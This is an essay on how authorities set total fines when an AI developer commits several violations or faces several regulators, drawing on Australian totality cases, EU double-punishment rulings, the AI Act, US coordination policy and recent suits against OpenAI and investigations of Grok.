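A total fine can stay below every ceiling and still be too high or too low, so the authority checks it once more before imposing it. When a person faces several prison terms, Australian judges ask at this stage whether the total is proportionate to the gravity of everything the person did, and whether it would be "crushing" in light of the person's record and prospects. Justice Edelman described both questions in the High Court of Australia's *Australian Building and Construction Commissioner v Pattinson* (2022).

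No court can send a company to prison, and the same fine can be much more severe for one company than for another. A €40 million fine is less than one day's turnover for the invented developer, which turns over €20 billion a year, but four years' turnover for a start-up that turns over €10 million a year. An authority checking the total therefore needs something to compare it with.

### Five yardsticks

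Harm is the most obvious measure to check the total against, but some breaches cause no harm, and the harm from others sometimes cannot be measured. In the invented case, the regulator could estimate what the hospital shutdown cost the patients and the hospital, and check that the total bears some relation to that sum. But the false answer to the regulator harmed no patient, and a developer that skips a risk assessment may happen to harm nobody. In the real Australian Clinical Labs case, the Federal Court of Australia could not put a figure on the loss and relied on the potential for financial harm, distress and inconvenience.

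Gain covers what the company earned from the violations and what it saved. If the developer released its model two months early by skipping the risk assessment, and earned an extra €30 million as a result, fines totalling €25 million would leave it better off than if it had obeyed the law. Gain is therefore a good minimum for the total. It works poorly as a cap, because a company can save very little by neglecting a server and still cause enormous harm.

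Turnover is easy to find in a company's accounts, and the EU AI Act uses it to set maximum fines. But it measures the company's size, not the seriousness of what the company did. It is also only a rough guide to what the company can afford, since a developer with a turnover of €20 billion may be making a loss.

An assessment of ability to pay also covers profits, assets and debts, and is the closest equivalent to asking whether a prison sentence is crushing. The authority still has to decide whose finances to examine, because a group of companies could keep few assets in the subsidiary that releases its models.

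An authority can also ask what sum would deter this company and others from similar violations. The answer depends partly on the other yardsticks, because it takes a larger penalty to change the behaviour of a company with more money or more to gain.

Australian judges weigh several factors together in an "instinctive synthesis", meaning that they arrive at a figure without assigning an amount to each factor. In the Australian Clinical Labs case, the factors the Federal Court considered included harm, profit, the company's size, whether the violations were deliberate, how senior the people responsible were and how far the company cooperated. The figure depends heavily on what the judges think the penalty is for.

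### What Pattinson left of totality

In September 2018, two workers arrived at a building site in Frankston, Victoria, to install solar panels. Kevin Pattinson, the union delegate on the site, told them they had to join a union to work there. The law forbids such a requirement, and neither of them could work that day because of what he said. Pattinson and his union, the CFMMEU, each committed two violations, one for each worker. The maximum penalty for the union was A$63,000 per violation.

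The union had broken the same workplace laws about 150 times since 2000. The trial judge thought it deserved the maximum penalty for each violation, but halved both penalties because the violations came from a single episode. This made the total A$63,000, the same as absorption would have produced. On appeal, the Federal Court cut this to A$38,000 for one violation and A$2,000 for the other. It reasoned that a penalty must be proportionate to how serious the conduct was, and that the maximum is reserved for the worst cases.

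The High Court restored the original penalties. Six of the seven judges held that the purpose of a civil penalty is "primarily, if not solely" to deter further violations, and that retribution has no part in it. In their view, a penalty is proportionate if it strikes a reasonable balance between deterrence and "oppressive severity", and it becomes oppressive when it exceeds what deterrence requires. A court can therefore impose the maximum for a fairly ordinary violation if nothing less would deter. The majority gave more weight to the union's determination and wealth than to anything Pattinson had said on the site. One branch of the union alone took in more than A$30 million a year, and the whole penalty was about 0.2% of that.

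The majority kept the totality principle but changed its purpose. It described totality and course of conduct as "analytical tools" that can help a judge decide how large a penalty is needed for deterrence. An Australian judge now asks whether a smaller total would deter just as well, rather than whether the total is just and appropriate for the offending as a whole.

The new question could help or hurt an AI developer. The invented developer would struggle to argue that €25 million is enough to deter it when even €40 million is less than its daily turnover. But the majority accepted that a modest penalty may be enough for a one-off mistake, or where the union has disciplined the official responsible. A developer that had replaced the managers who neglected security could make a similar argument.

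Justice Edelman accepted that earlier decisions required deterrence to come first, but thought this could produce serious injustice. In one of his examples, a billion-dollar company commits many grave violations that endanger the public, although nobody in the company knows of or wants them. Public outrage then leads the company and its competitors to fix their systems so thoroughly that a repeat is very unlikely. If deterrence is the purpose, the company should pay almost nothing. In his other example, a person of modest means commits one trivial violation of a law that many others openly defy, and pays about A$10,000 as a warning to them.

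An AI company might make an argument close to the first example after a widely reported incident. OpenAI responded to California's lawsuit by saying that it had already strengthened its safeguards. If a court believed that OpenAI and other developers had done this, a penalty based only on deterrence could be very small, however dangerous the original tests were.

Edelman also disagreed about the nature of totality, which he saw as a rule about what an offender deserves. Since the courts had never abandoned it, he concluded that deterrence could not be the only purpose of civil penalties. He is probably right about where the principle came from, because the High Court in *Mill* was concerned with injustice to the prisoner, not with how many years would deter robbers. But the majority's version is also workable, because if each of four fines is large enough to make a company repair its whole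 safety process, their sum is more than deterrence requires.

The two views lead to different results when only the full sum would deter. The government's lawyer argued that the trial judge could have fined the union A$126,000, the maximum for both violations, even though they came from one episode. Edelman found this argument hard to fault under the existing law, even if the union deserved less than half that amount. Under the majority's approach, then, a company can hardly rely on totality if a smaller fine would not deter it.

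The sum that deters is also hard to find in practice. Edelman thought courts almost never have enough evidence to identify it, and compared the attempt to looking in a haystack for a needle that "probably does not exist". A regulator fining an AI developer would need to know how its managers weigh a possible fine against the advantage of releasing a model first, which the company's accounts will not show.

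In *Pattinson*, the court was also interpreting the word "appropriate" in an Australian workplace law. Edelman noted that Parliament could change the rule by using a word such as "proportionality" instead. Fines under the EU AI Act must be proportionate as well as dissuasive, so a European court would have a stronger textual basis for asking what the developer deserves.

### Australian Clinical Labs

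The Federal Court relied on *Pattinson* in the case about the data breach at Australian Clinical Labs. The company bought the assets of a smaller pathology business, Medlab, in December 2021, about two months before the attack. Medlab's server ran a version of Windows that Microsoft had stopped supporting in January 2020. Medlab's firewalls deleted their records after an hour, and its files were not encrypted. After the attack, a contractor monitored only three of at least 127 affected computers, and the company accepted the contractor's advice that the hackers had taken nothing.

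The maximum penalty for a company was A$2.22 million per violation. With one violation for each of about 223,000 people, the theoretical maximum for the poor security alone was A$495.06 billion, nearly 500 times the company's annual revenue. The company actually paid A$4.2 million for it, or about A$19 per person. The inadequate assessment and the late notification counted as one violation each, and the penalty for each was A$800,000, about 36% of the maximum.

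The table compares the A$5.8 million total with several possible yardsticks.

| Yardstick | Amount | The total as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| All the legal maximums added together | A$495 billion | 0.001% |
| Revenue, year to June 2022 | A$995.6 million | 0.6% |
| Net profit, year to June 2022 | A$178.2 million | 3.3% |
| Net profit, year to June 2023 | A$41.7 million | 13.9% |
| Financial gain from the violations | None, according to the judge | – |

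The High Court said in *Pattinson* that there must be "some reasonable relationship" between the theoretical maximum and the final penalty. That relationship is hard to see here. Once the count of violations reaches hundreds of thousands, the maximum is no longer a useful guide, and the judge has to set the penalty on some other basis. The count still mattered, because treating the poor security as a single violation would have capped the penalty for it at A$2.22 million, about half of what the company paid.

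The judge had some reservations about the A$5.8 million total. The violations were extensive, the stolen data included passport numbers and health information, senior managers had been involved in the response, and the company was large. On their own, these points suggested to him that the total was "manifestly inadequate". He weighed them against the company's clean record, admissions, cooperation and apology, and the security improvements it had begun before the attack. He also noted that the company had made no financial gain and had not broken the law deliberately, and that all the security violations came from one course of conduct.

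He mentioned totality only after that, as "a final check". He concluded that the total was within the permissible range, but did not say whether the principle had reduced it, or by how much. He also did not explain how a larger sum might have been oppressive for a company that made a profit of A$41.7 million even in the weaker year after the attack. The case shows that an Australian court will apply a totality check to a company's penalties for a data breach, but it shows little about what the check involves.

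The parties' agreement on the amounts also limits the decision's value as a precedent. When both sides propose a penalty, an Australian judge recognises that it is probably a compromise and will generally accept it if it falls within the permissible range, without asking what he or she would have imposed. Judges do this because predictable outcomes encourage companies to admit violations. In a contested case with similar facts, a judge could impose a much higher total without contradicting this decision.

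The decision to count people is somewhat stronger because, although both sides had agreed on that as well, the judge gave his own reasons. The Act's stated aim is to protect the privacy of individuals, and the provision refers to serious interference with the privacy of "an individual".

Larger cases will test the method. According to MinterEllison's *Landmark decision*, the regulator was also pursuing the health insurer Medibank and the telecommunications company Optus over breaches that each affected more than 9.5 million people. At A$2.22 million per person, the theoretical maximum in each case would be about A$21 trillion. At the A$19 or so per person that Australian Clinical Labs paid, each penalty would be almost A$180 million. The judgment does not require courts to use that rate, but the regulator could propose it as a starting point.

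### Setting a fine beside other orders

A company often faces more than a fine. California, for example, is seeking more than civil penalties in its suit against OpenAI. If the authority checks only the fines, it can miss a disproportionate total.

Disgorgement, an order to hand over profits from breaking the law, overlaps most directly with a fine. Suppose €15 million of the invented developer's €40 million fine is meant to remove the profit from its early release. If a court also orders the developer to hand over that €15 million, it loses the same profit twice. Reducing the fine to €25 million would fix this, and the developer would still pay €40 million in all. The authority can only make this reduction if it has recorded how much of the fine was meant to remove the profit.

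Withdrawal orders are harder to weigh. Suppose the regulator orders the developer to take the model off the market until its security is adequate, and this costs the developer €100 million in sales. The developer has a weak case for counting most of that loss as punishment, because it was not entitled to sell the model in that condition, and competitors that secured their models before selling them bore the cost and delay of doing so. Its case is stronger if the order goes further than safety requires. If the regulator took all of the developer's models off the market for a year when only one was unsafe, much of the loss would act as an extra penalty, and the regulator should consider it in the final check.

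The same reasoning applies to an injunction that makes a company change its practices. The ordinary cost of obeying the law should not reduce a fine for breaking it, or companies that complied from the start would be worse off than those that waited for a court order.

English criminal courts keep track of these overlaps by linking each order to an offence. Under the Sentencing Council's consultation draft on totality, a court must attribute compensation and any other necessary orders to the relevant offence, and avoid double counting when it imposes separate fines. In the invented case, a regulator could link the patients' compensation and the withdrawal order to the poor security. It could link an order to publish a correction with the misleading statement. The compensation might then justify a lower fine for the poor security, but it would not affect the fine for lying to the regulator.

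### Luxembourg's fine on Amazon

A company can also argue that an authority should not have imposed a fine at all, because another measure would have been enough. A version of this argument helped Amazon overturn a €746 million fine.

Luxembourg's data protection regulator, the CNPD, fined Amazon in July 2021 for targeting advertisements with personal data without a valid legal basis, informing people poorly and failing to respect several of their rights under the GDPR. It also ordered Amazon to comply, with a penalty of €746,000 for each day of delay. Luxembourg's Administrative Court annulled the decision on 12 March 2026 and sent the case back to the regulator (Paperjam, 2026). The court upheld most of the findings that Amazon had broken the law but objected to how the CNPD had moved from those findings to a fine.

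The CNPD had never established that Amazon was at fault and had treated fault only as one factor in calculating the fine. In two judgments of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that authorities can fine a company under the GDPR only for intentional or negligent violations. The CNPD's decision was overturned even though it came more than two years before those judgments. The trade publication PPC Land (2026) explains that the Court's interpretation applies from the day the GDPR took effect. Negligence is not very hard to establish, because a company is negligent if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful, whether or not it realised this.

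The other main objection was that the CNPD had imposed the fine almost automatically. The GDPR lets authorities issue warnings, reprimands and compliance orders, restrict the use of data, and impose fines, either alongside the other measures or instead of them. According to PPC Land, the CNPD had considered whether a fine was justified and how large it should be, but not whether another measure would suit the case better. During the litigation, the CNPD described fines as "the rule". The court held that the regulator had to make a real choice among the measures, but did not hold that a fine was wrong.

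The CNPD's statement (2026) and the summary in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Aperçu des mois de février et mars 2026* (2026) mention only the question of negligence, not this second objection. Paperjam and PPC Land describe it, and PPC Land reports that either objection was enough to invalidate the fine. The CNPD's record suggests that the court had identified a real habit. Six of the seven corrective measures the regulator took in 2025 were fines, according to CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in Luxemburg* (2026).

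The court also removed from the case the CNPD's separate finding that Amazon had violated people's right to object to the use of their data, because the CNPD had not warned the company of this charge during the investigation. Losing one violation is a particular problem for a combined fine, because somebody has to work out the total again unless the authority has published a separate amount for each violation.

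For an authority dealing with several AI violations, the ruling affects the steps before the final check. According to PPC Land, the CNPD must now assess negligence for each violation and then choose among all the available measures. Article 101 of the AI Act also makes intention or negligence a condition for a fine. A regulator in the invented case would therefore need to establish fault separately for the late report and the poor security, and consider for each whether an order would be enough. If it chose a reprimand for the late report, that violation would add nothing to the total, even under stacking.

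The CNPD is preparing a new decision with the other 26 EU data protection authorities, as RTL Lëtzebuerg's *No Annulatioun vu 746 Milliounen Euro Strof* (2026) reported in August. The regulator will have to decide how much weight to give Amazon's later compliance. By January 2026 the company was asking users for consent, and the regulator accepted that this was lawful. Amazon could argue that the compliance order worked and that no fine is needed. But it changed its practices while facing a €746 million fine, and a court had suspended enforcement of the order in December 2021, so it is difficult to attribute the change to the order. An order to comply also does not address the years in which Amazon used people's data unlawfully. If the regulator thinks those years deserve a penalty, it still has good reason to impose a fine, provided it can show negligence.

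## When several authorities punish the same incident

In the Amazon case, a single regulator set the whole fine. An AI incident can involve separate authorities for AI, privacy and cybersecurity, sometimes in several countries. Each may find its own total proportionate without anyone checking the combined amount the company pays.

Suppose the badly protected server in the invented case also held customers' conversations with the model, and the thieves took those too. For the same poor security, an AI authority fines the developer €25 million and a privacy authority fines it €20 million. Each fine may be defensible, but neither authority has decided that the developer should pay €45 million in total.

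The High Court of Australia dealt with this problem in *Mill*, where courts in two states had sentenced the same robber. It asked what total sentence a single court would have imposed for all the offences. An authority setting a fine can ask the same question, but only if it knows about the other case and the law lets it adjust its own fine.

### Barring, crediting and considering

A law can bar an authority from fining a company that has already paid another authority for the same conduct. It can instead require the authority to subtract the earlier fine from the new one, which is called crediting. The weakest rule requires the authority only to consider the earlier fine and leaves any reduction to its judgement.

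Suppose one authority would fine a company €10 million and another would fine it €25 million for exactly the same conduct. The table shows the company's total fine, depending on which authority acts first.

| Rule | €10 million fine comes first | €25 million fine comes first |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | €35 million | €35 million |
| Considering | €25 million to €35 million | €25 million to €35 million |
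| Crediting in full | €25 million | €25 million |
| Barring | €10 million | €25 million |

If the first fine bars a second, the total depends on which authority acts first, whereas full crediting gives the same total in either order. But full crediting is right only if both fines punish the same wrong. If only €4 million of the smaller fine is for conduct that the larger one also punishes, the credit should be €4 million and the total €31 million.

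### The European rule against double punishment

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits trying or punishing anyone twice in criminal proceedings for the same offence, a rule known as *ne bis in idem*. The rule can also cover administrative fines, because courts consider the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty as well as whether the law calls the offence criminal. It would probably cover large fines under the AI Act.

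The Court of Justice of the European Union's *bpost* (2022) is the leading judgment on fines from two authorities. Bpost, the Belgian postal company, introduced a new discount system in 2010. The postal regulator fined it €2.3 million in July 2011 for discriminating between customers. In December 2012 the competition authority fined it about €37.4 million because it considered the same discounts an abuse of a dominant position.

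The rule applies only if there is an earlier final decision on the merits and both cases concern identical facts, not merely similar ones. Facts are identical when they involve the same offender and events that are inextricably linked in time and space. The Court held that it is irrelevant whether the two laws protect the same legal interest, although courts had considered this in earlier competition cases. An AI authority therefore cannot escape the rule just because its law protects safety and the other authority's law protects privacy.

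The different purposes of the two laws can still justify a second fine. The Court allowed one on identical facts if the laws pursue distinct, complementary aims and several other conditions hold. Clear rules must let the company predict which conduct could lead to both fines and know that the authorities will coordinate. The authorities must then actually coordinate and act close together in time. The later authority must take the earlier penalty into account, and the penalties together must correspond to the seriousness of the offences, which is very close to applying the totality principle across two authorities.

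The Court left the outcome to the Belgian judges but gave them guidance. It thought that decisions almost 17 months apart were close enough in time, given how complex competition cases are. It also thought that the second fine, which was 16 times the first, was not disproportionate just because it was larger.

If the conditions are not met, the later authority breaks the rule simply by bringing its case, and the company escapes the whole second fine, not just the excessive part. Authorities that fail to coordinate run this risk.

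The competition authority had taken the €2.3 million postal fine into account, but in March 2016 the Brussels Court of Appeal annulled that fine because the discounts had not been discriminatory. If the competition authority had subtracted the full amount, bpost would have received credit for a fine it no longer owed. An authority can prevent this by making any credit conditional on the earlier fine surviving an appeal.

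Bpost could still invoke *ne bis in idem* after winning, because an acquittal on the merits counts as a final decision. OpenAI's victory in Rome probably would not count as one, because the court ruled on the Italian regulator's powers and did not decide whether OpenAI broke the privacy rules.

The protection would be narrow for the invented developer. The AI authority and the privacy authority would rely on the same facts about the server, but the developer's false answer about its risk assessment involves different facts. A final privacy fine for the theft would therefore not stop the AI authority from punishing the lie.

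### Fines from several countries

The Court decided *Nordzucker*, a case involving two countries, on the same day as *bpost*. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Duplication of proceedings and penalties of a criminal nature in competition law* (2022) summarises the case. Two German sugar producers, Nordzucker and Südzucker, had discussed the Austrian sugar market in a telephone call. Germany's competition authority mentioned the call in a final decision that fined Südzucker €195.5 million. Austria's authority later relied on the same call to seek another fine.

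The Court held that the Austrian authority could go ahead unless the German decision was based on the cartel's purpose or effects in Austria. A mention of the call in that decision was not enough to stop a second case. The Court also held that *ne bis in idem* applies even where a cooperating company faces only a formal finding that it broke the law, with no fine.

By analogy, a German authority could fine an AI developer for harm to patients in Germany and an Austrian authority could fine it for harm to patients in Austria, provided the German decision had not already counted the Austrian patients. Failure to carry out a risk assessment is harder to divide by country because it is a single omission. If each authority imposed the full fine for it, the developer would pay twice.

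The European fines on Clearview AI raise a similar difficulty. Privacy authorities in several countries separately fined the American company over the facial recognition database it built from photographs on the internet. Each authority had a legitimate interest in protecting its own residents' privacy. Adding the fines together is reasonable if each authority based its fine only on the people in its own country, but not if each based it on the size of the whole database.

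Clearview had no establishment in the EU, so it could not rely on a lead authority to set a single fine covering people in every member state.

### Earlier fines under the AI Act and NIS 2

Under paragraph 7 of *Article 99*, national authorities must consider two kinds of earlier fine "as appropriate". Point (b) covers fines for the same infringement from other market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the AI Act. Point (c) covers fines from other authorities for breaking other EU or national law through the same activity or omission. A privacy fine for the badly protected server would fall under point (c).

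Both points require the authority only to consider the earlier fine when it decides whether to impose its own and when it sets the amount. The authority could then decide that the earlier fine is enough, or it could impose its own fine without any reduction.

The wording covers only fines that authorities have "already" imposed, so two authorities preparing fines at the same time could each assume that the other will make the adjustment. It is also unclear whether "national law" includes the law of non-EU countries, such as a Californian statute. An authority can still consider pending or foreign fines, because it must take all relevant circumstances into account, but a developer would have a weaker basis for insisting that it do so.

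Article 101 has no such factor. In the text published by the European Commission, its only factors are the infringement itself, proportionality and any commitments the provider has made.

A provider can still argue that ignoring an earlier fine would be disproportionate. If the facts are identical and the earlier decision is final, it can also rely on *bpost*. Article 101's silence could even help the provider, because a second fine requires rules that make coordination between the authorities predictable, and the Commission would have to find those rules elsewhere in EU law.

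Article 35(2) of the NIS 2 directive, an EU law on cybersecurity, bars a cybersecurity authority from fining a company for conduct that a privacy authority has already punished with a fine under the GDPR. The cybersecurity authority can still use other measures, such as ordering the company to improve its security.

This bar works in only one direction. If the cybersecurity authority acts first, Article 35(2) does not stop the privacy authority from adding a fine, although *ne bis in idem* might. The bar also applies whatever the size of the GDPR fine, so a fine of €100,000 rules out a cybersecurity fine just as one of €100 million would.

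### The American policy against "piling on"

In May 2018, Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein introduced a policy for federal prosecutors whose cases overlap with those of other authorities. Lawyers call it the anti-piling-on policy. Its text is in *Coordination of Parallel Criminal, Civil, Regulatory, and Administrative Proceedings*, part of the U.S. Department of Justice's manual for its attorneys.

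The policy is firmest about fines from different parts of the Department. Attorneys there should coordinate to avoid unnecessary duplicate penalties for the same misconduct, and consider what the company is paying to other parts of the Department. With other federal, state, local or foreign authorities, the Department should only "endeavor, as appropriate" to coordinate and consider the amounts paid. Relevant factors include how egregious the misconduct was, the risk of delay, and how promptly the company disclosed the misconduct to the Department itself.

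Unlike Article 99, the policy also covers penalties that are not yet final, so a prosecutor can discuss a combined total with a regulator before either announces a figure. The policy allows for payments that compensate victims or recover public money, so a company cannot count every dollar it owes as part of the penalty.

In a memo of 5 June 2025, the U.S. Department of Justice restated the policy but made credit harder to obtain, giving priority to compensating victims. The law firm Debevoise (2025) reads the memo as making relief for victims a core condition for credit, and warns that companies may pay more overall where individual victims can be identified. If an AI developer's stolen model had harmed hospital patients, the developer would probably get more credit for a settlement that paid the patients than for a fine paid to a state treasury.

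According to WilmerHale's *New Internal DOJ Guidance on Compensating Victims and Coordinating Corporate Penalties* (2025), the memo's other factors include where the misconduct had its effects, when each authority expects to finish, and whether the company made timely and genuine efforts to coordinate. The law firm sees no direct contradiction between the memo and the 2018 policy. The Department released its first department-wide corporate enforcement policy on 10 March 2026, as AGG's *DOJ Issues First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* explains, but the anti-piling-on text was still in the manual in late April.

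All of this guides only the Department's own attorneys. No general rule requires a state to credit what a company has already paid to another state or to the federal government. This gap is serious for AI because the American laws that punish developers for safety failures are mainly state laws.

### Nine states against OpenAI

Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, each in its own courts: Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia (Platformer, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*). They allege that ChatGPT reinforces users' delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and helps people plan violence, while OpenAI presents it as safe. OpenAI said it wanted AI policies that apply to the whole industry (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Florida had already sued OpenAI in June.

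Even if all nine states won, their combined penalties would not necessarily punish OpenAI more than once for the same wrong, because a teenager harmed in Iowa is a different victim from one harmed in Arizona. If each judge sets a penalty only for the harm to people in that state, the total grows with the number of victims, as it should.

The penalties overlap when judges aim at deterrence. Suppose $400 million would be enough to make OpenAI change how it designs ChatGPT everywhere. If eight judges each imposed that amount, OpenAI would pay $3.2 billion, eight times what deterrence required. Each judge could avoid this by setting separate amounts for harm to local residents and for deterrence, and reducing only the deterrence amount when another court has already imposed one.

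The states also want orders that would reach well beyond their borders. According to the Platformer article, which cites Reuters, they asked courts to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving AI models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. OpenAI could struggle to obey eight orders that define alignment differently, even though it can pay eight penalties. If one court granted such an order, the others would have less reason to impose a large penalty for the same purpose.

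California's separate suit over the Hugging Face attack concerns mostly different events. Some overlap is still possible, because Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) indicates that states' complaints also cover AI agents that hack. If two states punish OpenAI for the same misleading statement about its safeguards, their judges will need to know which deceived people each penalty covers.

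States can instead negotiate one joint settlement and divide it, which requires no rule on crediting. In August 2026 Meta reached a settlement worth up to $18 billion that resolved nearly every state's claims over harm to children. The 42 states investigating OpenAI together, led by New York, could still do the same. But a state can also go to trial, as New Mexico did against Meta in a case that produced $375 million in civil penalties and another $567 million in relief.

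### The investigations of Grok

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to turn photographs of real people into sexualised images. At least 23,000 of the results were images of child sexual abuse, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). Regulators responded under several laws.

| Authority | Law | Company | Progress |
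|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator | Online Safety Act | X Internet Unlimited Company | Opened 12 January 2026; no finding by 14 October |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | X | Opened 26 January 2026; undecided on 3 December |
| Canada's privacy commissioner | Federal privacy law | X Corp. and xAI | Found violations in June 2026 |

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) and the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) give the dates of the British and EU cases. BNN Bloomberg's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (2026) reported the Canadian finding. Junet's *Grok, X et xAI épinglés au Canada pour des deepfakes sexualisés* (2026) reports that the commissioner concluded the companies had launched the tool without sufficient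 protections or an adequate assessment. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes* notes that the UK's Information Commissioner's Office also opened an investigation, so two British regulators are examining the same affair.

*Ne bis in idem* would give X little help here. The Charter covers only decisions made within the EU, so a British fine would not stop the Commission from imposing its own. The rule also applies only to repeated proceedings against the same legal person, and these investigations name different companies. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that X should have included it in its risk assessments. Her argument is persuasive, but if regulators treat X and xAI as one business when they judge the harm, they should do the same when they add up the fines.

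The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, before the Grok investigation began, over its advertising transparency, researchers' access to data and the design of its interface, according to The Paypers' *European Commission probes X over Grok under Digital Services Act*. That fine was for different conduct, so X has no good claim to credit for it in the Grok case.

Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. A limit based on worldwide revenue makes sense for one regulator, because it stops a large company from treating the fine as trivial. But ten national regulators with the same power could together fine a company an entire year's revenue for one worldwide product failure, without any of them exceeding its own limit.

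Ofcom has narrowed its case to illegal content. It made no findings on the duties to protect children from harmful content and said it might return to them. Under the EU test, a company could not rely on that kind of decision to block a later case, because the regulator has not ruled on the merits.

The overlap will be greater if something similar happens again in the EU, because the AI Act's ban on tools for making intimate images without consent now applies. The same images could lead to fines under both that Act and the Digital Services Act. Article 99 of the AI Act would require a national authority to consider the other fine, but the authority could still add its own in full.

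### Who should go first

Which authority should go first depends on the rule. Under a bar, the authority with the most serious case should go first, because a smaller fine imposed first would exclude the larger one. Under crediting, that authority should usually go last. Suppose the fines from all the authorities should total €22 million. If the first authority fines the developer €10 million, the next can set its fine at €12 million. If the first fine is €25 million, the next authority can reduce its own to zero and the total will still be €3 million too high.

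While other authorities wait for a slow one to prepare the largest fine, a developer might keep an unsafe model on the market. An authority with a smaller case can order the developer to fix the model immediately and leave the fine until later.

A small early fine can protect a developer from a larger one, most clearly under NIS 2. A company that expects a heavy cybersecurity fine has a strong reason to settle quickly with a lenient privacy authority. Under *ne bis in idem*, it also has a reason not to appeal, because the first fine protects it only once the decision is final. Accepting a €2 million fine could so save the company far more than appealing to reduce it to €1 million.

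The *bpost* conditions limit this tactic, because a later authority can still impose a much larger fine if it has coordinated with the earlier one. The later authority therefore needs to hear about a settlement before it becomes final. An authority that settles early can help by naming the exact conduct, period and places its fine covers, and by asking the developer which other authorities are investigating. The American memo also discourages the tactic by taking into account a company's genuine efforts to coordinate, so a developer that hides one investigation from another authority risks losing its credit.

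## Whether several breaches deserve less than the sum of their penalties

An authority that lowers a company's total fine because its violations are related assumes that the company can deserve less than the sum of the individual fines. In criminal law, such a reduction is often called a "bulk discount". The debate about it mostly concerns prison sentences, but Bagaric and Alexander (2013) point out in *Rehabilitating Totality in Sentencing* that Australian courts also apply totality to fines and civil penalties, and they intend their proposals to cover these.

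### The bulk-discount objection

In *More than one Crime?*, Roberts and Harris explain that a court might sentence a man who commits five burglaries in one evening to a total of two years in prison. If he had committed them over two years and been sentenced after each, he might have received terms of one, one and a half, two, three and four years, which add up to eleven and a half. The terms increase because many countries punish repeat offenders more severely each time.

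This difference is hardest to defend on a retributive theory, which holds that offenders should receive what they deserve for past wrongs, whatever the effect on future crime. Bagaric and Alexander argue that five rapes cause the same total harm whether one man commits them or five men do. They want a principled reason for giving an offender less when a court sentences him for all his crimes together instead of after each one, since which of these happens is often a matter of luck. The Leiden Law Blog notes that the discount grows as the offender does more harm.

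A developer could benefit in the same way. If the regulator in the invented case discovered the four violations one at a time and fined each separately, the developer would pay €40 million. If the regulator discovered them together and set a total fine of €25 million, the developer would save €15 million, even though it had told the same lie and the patients had suffered just as much.

What a developer deserves matters less in Australia, because the High Court ruled out retribution in *Pattinson*, than under the EU AI Act, which requires proportionate fines. *Sentencing for multiple crimes* (2017), edited by Ryberg, Roberts and de Keijser, collects many of the attempts to justify the discount.

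### One decision, or no earlier warning

Someone who commits five crimes before any conviction may be less to blame than someone who offends again after each punishment. The second person has ignored what theorists call "normative breaks", which are occasions, such as a conviction, when the state formally tells an offender that the conduct was wrong. Andreas von Hirsch discusses this idea in *Multiple-Offense Sentencing*, and Natalia Vibla uses it to support a discount in *Toward a Theoretical and Practical Model for Multiple-Offense Sentencing*.

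In a related argument, Bagaric and Alexander think that offenders sentenced only once, after all their offences, should get only a small discount, because they missed earlier chances to reform. They reviewed research on reoffending and concluded that harsh punishment does not frighten offenders into obeying the law, but that some treatment programmes, especially for sex offenders and drug users, do reduce reoffending. They think the discount should be the same whether the offences are similar or different.

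Ashworth and Wasik (2017), in *Sentencing the Multiple Offender*, doubt that the lack of an earlier warning matters enough to justify the discount, because these offenders usually knew they were committing crimes. The lack of a warning is also only a reason not to add a surcharge for ignoring earlier punishments, not a reason to penalize five first offences less than five times as much as one.

New York's RAISE Act illustrates the difference, because its maximum penalty rises from $1 million for the first violation to $3 million for each later one. If the state had never penalised or warned the developer before, a court could fairly apply the $1 million maximum to all four violations. That would lower the total maximum from $10 million to $4 million, but the argument doesn't support going any lower.

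The research on reoffending helps companies even less, because it concerns treatment programmes for prisoners and does not show whether an early fine would have led a developer to secure its server.

Another version of the argument is that breaches deserve less punishment when they result from a single decision, but the number of decisions is a poor measure of fault. A manager who cancels the safety tests for three models on three separate occasions has two more chances to reconsider than one who cancels them all in one email. But a single decision can also show more fault. A developer that plans in advance to neglect security, mislead its customers and obstruct the regulator is worse than one that drifts into each of these separately. A regulator would do better to ask what the managers knew when they made their decisions.

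### Crushing totals and mercy

Some arguments for reducing the total rely on how a long sentence affects the person who serves it. Dhami cites the criminologist Anthony Bottoms's concern that adding up prison terms can crush offenders and leave them little chance of a worthwhile life after release. Some Australian judges have reasoned that a prison term's severity grows faster than its length, so a five-year term is more than five times as hard as a one-year term.

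Bagaric and Alexander reply that the opposite could be true, because a prisoner can lose a job and a reputation after even a short term, and a longer one may add little to that loss. They also observe that courts impose life sentences for single murders. If one offence can justify a crushing sentence, it is hard to see why several offences, which are more serious together, could not. Ashworth and Wasik agree that all long sentences are hard, even those for one crime. They accept a narrower limit based on human dignity, under which an offender should normally be able to serve the total within a lifetime.

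Fines do not become steadily harder to bear in this way. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, a fourth fine of €10 million is no greater a burden than the first. The total becomes crushing only as it approaches what the company can pay, and then abruptly. A start-up might survive one fine of €1 million but close after four.

A single fine of €4 million would close the start-up just as surely as several fines with the same total. Ability to pay is therefore a reason to limit any large fine, whether the developer broke one rule or several.

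When a fine closes a company, it also hurts people who did nothing wrong, such as its staff and the hospitals that depend on its software. Criminal courts face a similar problem when they sentence someone with a family. Bagaric and Alexander cite a ruling by the Court of Appeal of Victoria, Australia, that hardship to the family can justify mercy only in exceptional circumstances. An equally strict rule would make sense for companies. A regulator could first let the company pay over several years, and consider whether another firm would take over the staff and keep the software running. If neither would prevent serious harm to staff or customers, the regulator would have a good reason to reduce the fine. That reason would not affect how large a fine the company deserves.

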